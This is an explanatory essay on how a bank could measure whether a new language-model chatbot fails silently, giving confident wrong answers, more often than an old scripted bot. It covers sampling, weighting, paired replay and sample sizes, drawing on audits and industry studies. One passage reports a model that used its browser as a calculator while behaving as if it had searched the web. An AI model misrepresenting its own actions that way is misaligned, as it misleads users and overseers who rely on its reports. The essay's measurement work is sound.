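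Recording what an agent did is much more common than checking whether it was right. LangChain, a company that sells tools for building and monitoring agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people for its *State of Agent Engineering* in late 2025. About 89% had some way to trace what their agents did, but only 52% evaluated them on prepared test cases and 37% on live traffic. The real shares may be lower, because people who choose to answer a monitoring company's survey probably monitor their agents more than most.

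Once somebody suspects a failure, they can use a trace to investigate it. The trace for the question about the father's rent would contain the customer's message, the pages the assistant retrieved and the reply. But only a reviewer who knew the bank's rule could tell from it that the answer was wrong.

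## What production data would settle the question?

A bank could find out which side is right about its own chatbots by running the same random sample of real requests through the old one and the new one, and having people who know its rules check every result. No company or public body appears to have published such a study. These would be the steps:

1. Draw a random sample of customers' requests, however the conversations ended.
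2. Sort the requests into frequency bands without using either chatbot.
3. Run both chatbots on the same requests.
4. Judge each outcome against the bank's records or by expert review, never by the chatbot's own report.
5. Publish the failure rate and the silent share for each band.
6. Assign live customers at random to one chatbot or the other, and repeat the comparison.

In the examples below, the invented bank's old bot fails silently on 24% of rare requests and its new bot on 18%.

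### Drawing the sample

A team that reviews only the conversations behind complaints and alerts will miss most silent failures. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a deployed customer-service agent whose errors are labeled by staff when they take over a conversation. This is an easy way to find faults to fix. But a handoff is a visible event, so a bank that used only handoffs to estimate what share of its failures are silent would get a figure near zero.

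Surveys also miss many silent failures and may cover few customers. Canada's tax agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but auditors found that its surveys covered under 2% of answered calls, according to Daily Hive's *Canadians calling CRA face delays, often given wrong info, auditor general finds*.

Both bots also need to receive the same requests. People ask a more capable assistant harder questions, which distorts any comparison of last year's failure rate with this year's. A bot that fails on 5% of common requests and 20% of rare ones fails on 8% overall if a fifth of its requests are rare. If customers come to trust it and the rare share grows to two fifths, the overall rate rises to 11%, even though the bot's failure rates on common and rare requests haven't changed. Requests can also get harder within each of these groups, and sorting them by frequency doesn't correct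 for that.

The requests in the log depend on which bot was running at the time. Customers of the old bot may have learned not to ask it about a bereavement. The bank could take half the sample from before the change and half from after, then report the halves separately. It should also count a customer who rephrases the same request three times as one request, or requests to the worse bot will make up more of the sample.

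### Deciding which requests are rare

Builders usually find rare requests with the classifier's help. Manning's *Improving weak understanding for traditional AI*, a chapter from a handbook for chatbot builders, recommends grouping the messages that matched no intent and using the number of messages on each topic to decide which topics need a new intent. This makes sense for improving a bot but would invalidate the study. If the study defined rare requests as unmatched messages, the old bot would by definition have failed visibly on nearly all of them. And if the classifier had matched the message about the dead father to "change a standing order", the study would count that request as common and leave the bot's silent failure out of the results for rare requests.

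A language model's labels could favour the new bot in the same way, so people should sort the requests without seeing either bot's reply. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, shows how to check such labels. The researchers drew 200 conversations from each combination of chatbot persona and request type, 1,600 in all. Two human assistants classified them without knowing the persona or the model's label, and settled disagreements by discussion or with a third reviewer. The model's labels matched the final human labels in 83.9% of cases, with almost the same error rate for both personas. Most mismatches involved short, ambiguous or multi-purpose messages. The standing-order request is multi-purpose, since it combines a death and a payment, so automatic labels may be least reliable for rare requests.

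Nobody can list every rare type in advance. If 400 of 5,000 sorted requests were each the only one of their type, the Good–Turing estimate would be that about 8% of traffic belongs to types missing from the sample. The sorters should therefore list the common types and put everything else in the tail. The result also depends on how finely they divide requests. "Bereavement" may be a common type even though "move a dead parent's allotment payment" is rare. The bank should settle on its list before it sees any results, then repeat the analysis with a finer list to see whether the conclusion changes.

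### Oversampling the tail

A simple random sample contains too few rare requests. If a fifth of the bank's traffic is rare, 800 requests will include about 160 from the tail. For a proportion *p* and a sample of *n*, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a silent failure rate of 18%, the margin of error is 6.0 points either way for 160 requests and 3.8 points for 400. The bank could quickly sort 2,000 requests into rare and common, then fully check all of the roughly 400 rare ones and 400 of the 1,600 common ones.

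Half the checked sample now comes from the tail, so a plain average would overstate the bank's problems. To correct this, the bank weights the rate *r* in each band by that band's share of real traffic, *w*:

$$\hat r = \sum_b w_b\,\hat r_b, \qquad \text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\sum_b w_b^2\,\frac{\hat r_b(1-\hat r_b)}{n_b}}$$

If the new bot fails silently on 18% of rare requests and 2% of common ones, the unweighted average is 10%. The weighted rate is 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5.2%, with a margin of error of 1.3 points.

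A dispute in Canada shows how much weighting matters. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2025) reports that auditors who phoned the tax agency with general questions about individual taxes got accurate answers only 17% of the time. The agency replied in *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (Canada Revenue Agency, 2025) that its own monitoring showed 92% accuracy, and that general enquiries made up only about a fifth of calls. In the auditors' sample of recorded calls about individual taxes, staff correctly answered 93% of questions about a caller's own account. Weighting the 93% and 17% rates by the agency's four-to-one split gives an overall accuracy of about 78%, whereas a plain average gives 55%. The bank should also publish each band separately, because neither average would help a caller with a general question.

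### Running both bots

Each bot should run with the threshold or prompt it would use with real customers, since those settings partly determine whether a failure is visible. Both need the same documents and a test copy of the bank's records, so that the new bot can move a payment without affecting anyone's money.

Because every request goes through both bots, the bank can see what became of the old bot's visible failures. Here is one possible result for 100 rare requests:

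| | New bot correct | New bot fails visibly | New bot fails silently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot correct | 38 | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Old bot fails visibly | 25 | 1 | 10 | 36 |
| Old bot fails silently | 17 | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 80 | 2 | 18 | 100 |

Of the 36 requests on which the old bot failed visibly, the new bot handles 25 correctly and fails silently on 10. This comparison is the most direct test of the claim that language models mainly turn "I don't understand" into a confident error. The totals alone are not enough, because they would be the same if the new bot failed silently on any number of these 36 requests from 0 to 18.

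Replaying old conversations works less well after the first reply. If the old bot asked "Which payment?" and the new one asks "Are you the executor?", the customer's recorded answer fits only the old question. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues avoided this problem by taking random user messages from ChatGPT's logs, keeping the conversation up to that point and having a newer model write only the next reply. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But they were counting things such as banned content, which a single reply can contain, while whether a bot moves the right payment usually depends on the whole conversation.

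The bank therefore needs a live trial too. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, released each version of an agent to 1% of traffic before expanding it. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), also about Nubank's agents, points out that live tests expose customers to untested changes. For that reason, the bank should run the replay first. In the live trial, it should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a bot, so that someone who comes back with the same problem gets the same one. It can then check the records again after the next payment date, when a false success would show up.

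### Judging the outcomes

When a chatbot takes an action, reviewers can compare the records before and after with what the customer wanted and was entitled to. When it gives advice, they need someone who knows the rule, such as a member of the bereavement team. A model can help find the relevant passages, but Advani's judges were too easily swayed by a confident tone to make the decision.

Reading the conversations wouldn't be enough to settle the question, because some failures leave no trace in them. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, built an automated observer to read a personal assistant's output as its owner would. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left nothing in the output for such an observer to find, in some cases because a job had never run.

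Human reviewers make mistakes as well. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada re-checked a sample of the tax agency's quality reviews. The agency had rated 87% of calls about individual taxes accurate and complete, but the auditors found 84% accurate and only 74% complete. For business taxes, the agency's reviewers had passed every call, while the auditors found half incomplete. In one case, a reviewer had assessed only one answer and marked the whole call accurate, although the other answers were wrong.

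Such errors would matter most if they favoured one bot. A fluent wrong answer is probably easier to miss than an irrelevant scripted reply, so careless reviewing would make the new bot look better than it is. Hiding the bot's name helps only a little when its style identifies it. A second expert should re-check a random part of the sample, including outcomes the first expert passed.

### How many conversations?

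The live trial compares two separate groups of customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between silent-failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Telling a rate of 24% from one of 18% would take about 720 rare requests per bot (7.85 × 0.33 / 0.0036). Telling 20% from 18% would take about 6,000.

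In the replay, each request serves for both bots. The number of requests then depends on *D*, the share on which exactly one bot fails silently, and *d*, the difference between the two rates:

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(D-d^2)}{d^2}$$

In the table of 100 requests, the old bot alone fails silently on 18 and the new bot alone on 12, so *D* is 30% and the bank needs about 650 requests. If the bots shared 12 silent failures instead of 6, *D* would be 18% and about 385 requests would be enough. The best available hint about the actual overlap comes from Grote and colleagues, who gave language models and classifiers the same hidden-type messages. The two groups' mistakes overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, which would reduce the sample by only about a seventh. The better reason to pair is that it removes differences in the mix of requests.

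The weak hiding claim, that a larger share of failures is silent, takes less data to test. With 400 rare requests, the estimated silent share would be 40%, plus or minus 6 points, for the old bot's 240 failures and 90%, plus or minus 7 points, for the new bot's 80.

Testing whether the new bot has flattened the difference between common and rare requests requires enough failures on common requests, which are scarce. If the new bot fails on 5% of common requests and 20% of rare ones, 400 checks of each kind would put the ratio of the rare failure rate to the common one between about 2.5 and 6.4. The range for the old bot's ratio of 12 would be about 7.8 to 18.5, so the two bots could be told apart. But if the new bot failed on only 1% of common requests, 400 checks would find about four failures, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 7 to 54. A bank that checked almost nothing but rare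 requests couldn't test for flattening at all.

### What each result would mean

Both sides should agree on how to interpret the results before anyone sees them. The table gives possible results for the new bot, with the old bot's for comparison:

| Failure rate, common requests | Failure rate, rare requests | Silent share, rare requests | Silent failures per 100 rare requests | What it would support |
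|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 40% | 24 | (old bot) |
| 5% | 20% | 30% | 6 | Flattening only |
| 5% | 20% | 90% | 18 | Flattening and the weak hiding claim |
| 5% | 40% | 90% | 36 | Flattening and both hiding claims |
| 5% | 60% | 90% | 54 | Both hiding claims, no flattening |
| 1% | 20% | 40% | 8 | Neither side, though the bot is much better |

The silent share can rise through improvement alone, so critics should also commit to a number from the paired table. The claim that language models "mainly" hide failures implies that more than half of the old bot's visible failures become silent. In the example, 10 of 36 do, so that claim would fail even though the weak hiding claim holds.

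The bank should also say beforehand what it will do with an unclear result. Wu wrote down the rules for judging the automated observer before opening the data. The observer then ran for 12 days with the power to raise alarms and raised none. Under those rules, Wu reported the share of correct alarms as undefined instead of presenting the lack of alarms as a success. If the confidence interval for the difference in silent failures includes zero, the bank should say it doesn't know whether they rose or fell.

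### What existing studies lack

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have parts of this design:

| | Requests | Results by frequency | Old bot against new | Who or what judged the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Random sample of ChatGPT traffic | No | No, successive language models | Another model |
| Gupta and colleagues | Live customers of one bank | No | Partly, in live tests against earlier systems | Customers' ratings and whether they reached staff |
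| Office of the Auditor General of Canada | Test calls and a representative sample of recordings | No, by type of enquiry | Six questions only | Auditors |
| Rodrigues and Vas | Public test sets | Partly, by giving each type equal weight | Yes, on the same messages | Existing labels |

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. Across several models, their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on a kind of silent failure, in which the model used its browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the replay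 and the live system, so a bank's test copy would have to imitate its tools closely. The study left out business customers' traffic. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations in future and correcting for it, much as the bank would with its rare requests.

In Nubank's live tests, customer satisfaction improved for all five agents. But the main agent answered "Where is my card?", one of the bank's most common requests. Gupta and colleagues also note that a company can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases to staff, so the rating partly measures which conversations stay with the bot.

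Other companies have run randomised trials much larger than this question needs. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) covers about 2.56 million chats at Alibaba, but it tested AI suggestions for human staff. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) includes a shopping chatbot trial with 44,614 customers, but the control group got an automatic notice that no service was available, not an older bot.

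The British government has published one of the few reviews of live answers. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the assistant answers 88% of in-scope questions and that 90% of its answers are accurate. In the second pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. If the 90% applies to the questions it answered, then out of every 100 in-scope questions the assistant answers about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leaves 12 unanswered. Its silent share, meaning inaccurate answers as a share of all failures, is then about 42%, although many of the "inaccurate" answers were only incomplete. The review doesn't separate common requests from rare ones or compare the assistant with an older bot. The average may also hide lower accuracy on some topics. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot*, from a group that helps people on low incomes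 with tax, reports lower accuracy in its own, much smaller test of tax questions.

The Canadian auditors came closest to an independent comparison of an older chatbot with newer AI tools. They put six tax questions to Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, and to publicly available AI tools. Charlie answered two accurately and the AI tools five. With only six questions, chance could easily produce that gap. The agency now offers a generative chatbot, according to *CRA's online chat services*, so auditors could repeat the test with a few hundred questions drawn from real calls.

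Incident reports would help a bank decide where to look for failures but, like the publicly known cases, they don't give a failure rate. Wu supports an existing proposal for standard reports on AI agent failures, and would have them also include how long each failure went unnoticed and who noticed it.

### Why companies don't publish it

Companies already have much of the raw data needed. Nubank logs every tool call its agents make, with the inputs, outputs and errors. Pan and colleagues found that many companies also have people judge their agents' work, but the work they judge isn't necessarily a random sample.

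Reviewing the requests would take a lot of work, but not a prohibitive amount. Canada's tax agency spent more than 130,000 hours reviewing about 132,000 calls in a year, or roughly an hour each. At that rate, checking 720 rare requests for each of two bots would take about 1,440 hours, a little over 1% of the hours the agency spent.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold conversations than results. Nubank masks personal details and limits who can read its logs and for how long. A customer might still recognise a published message about a dead father's allotment, but a table of failure rates by band contains no messages.

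Companies probably withhold this data mainly for commercial and legal reasons. The first bank to admit silent failures on 18% of rare requests would look worse than competitors that publish only resolution rates, even if its bot were the best. After Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, a company may also hesitate to create a record showing that it knew about errors and hadn't corrected them.

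Outsiders can do only part of the work. OpenAI repeated its forecasts with 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the public data still gave a rough idea of how often models misbehaved. An outsider who replayed published customer-service messages, however, wouldn't have the bank's records, so they couldn't tell whether a payment had moved. A regulator with access to those records could run the study at several banks, use the same bands for all of them and publish only the tables.
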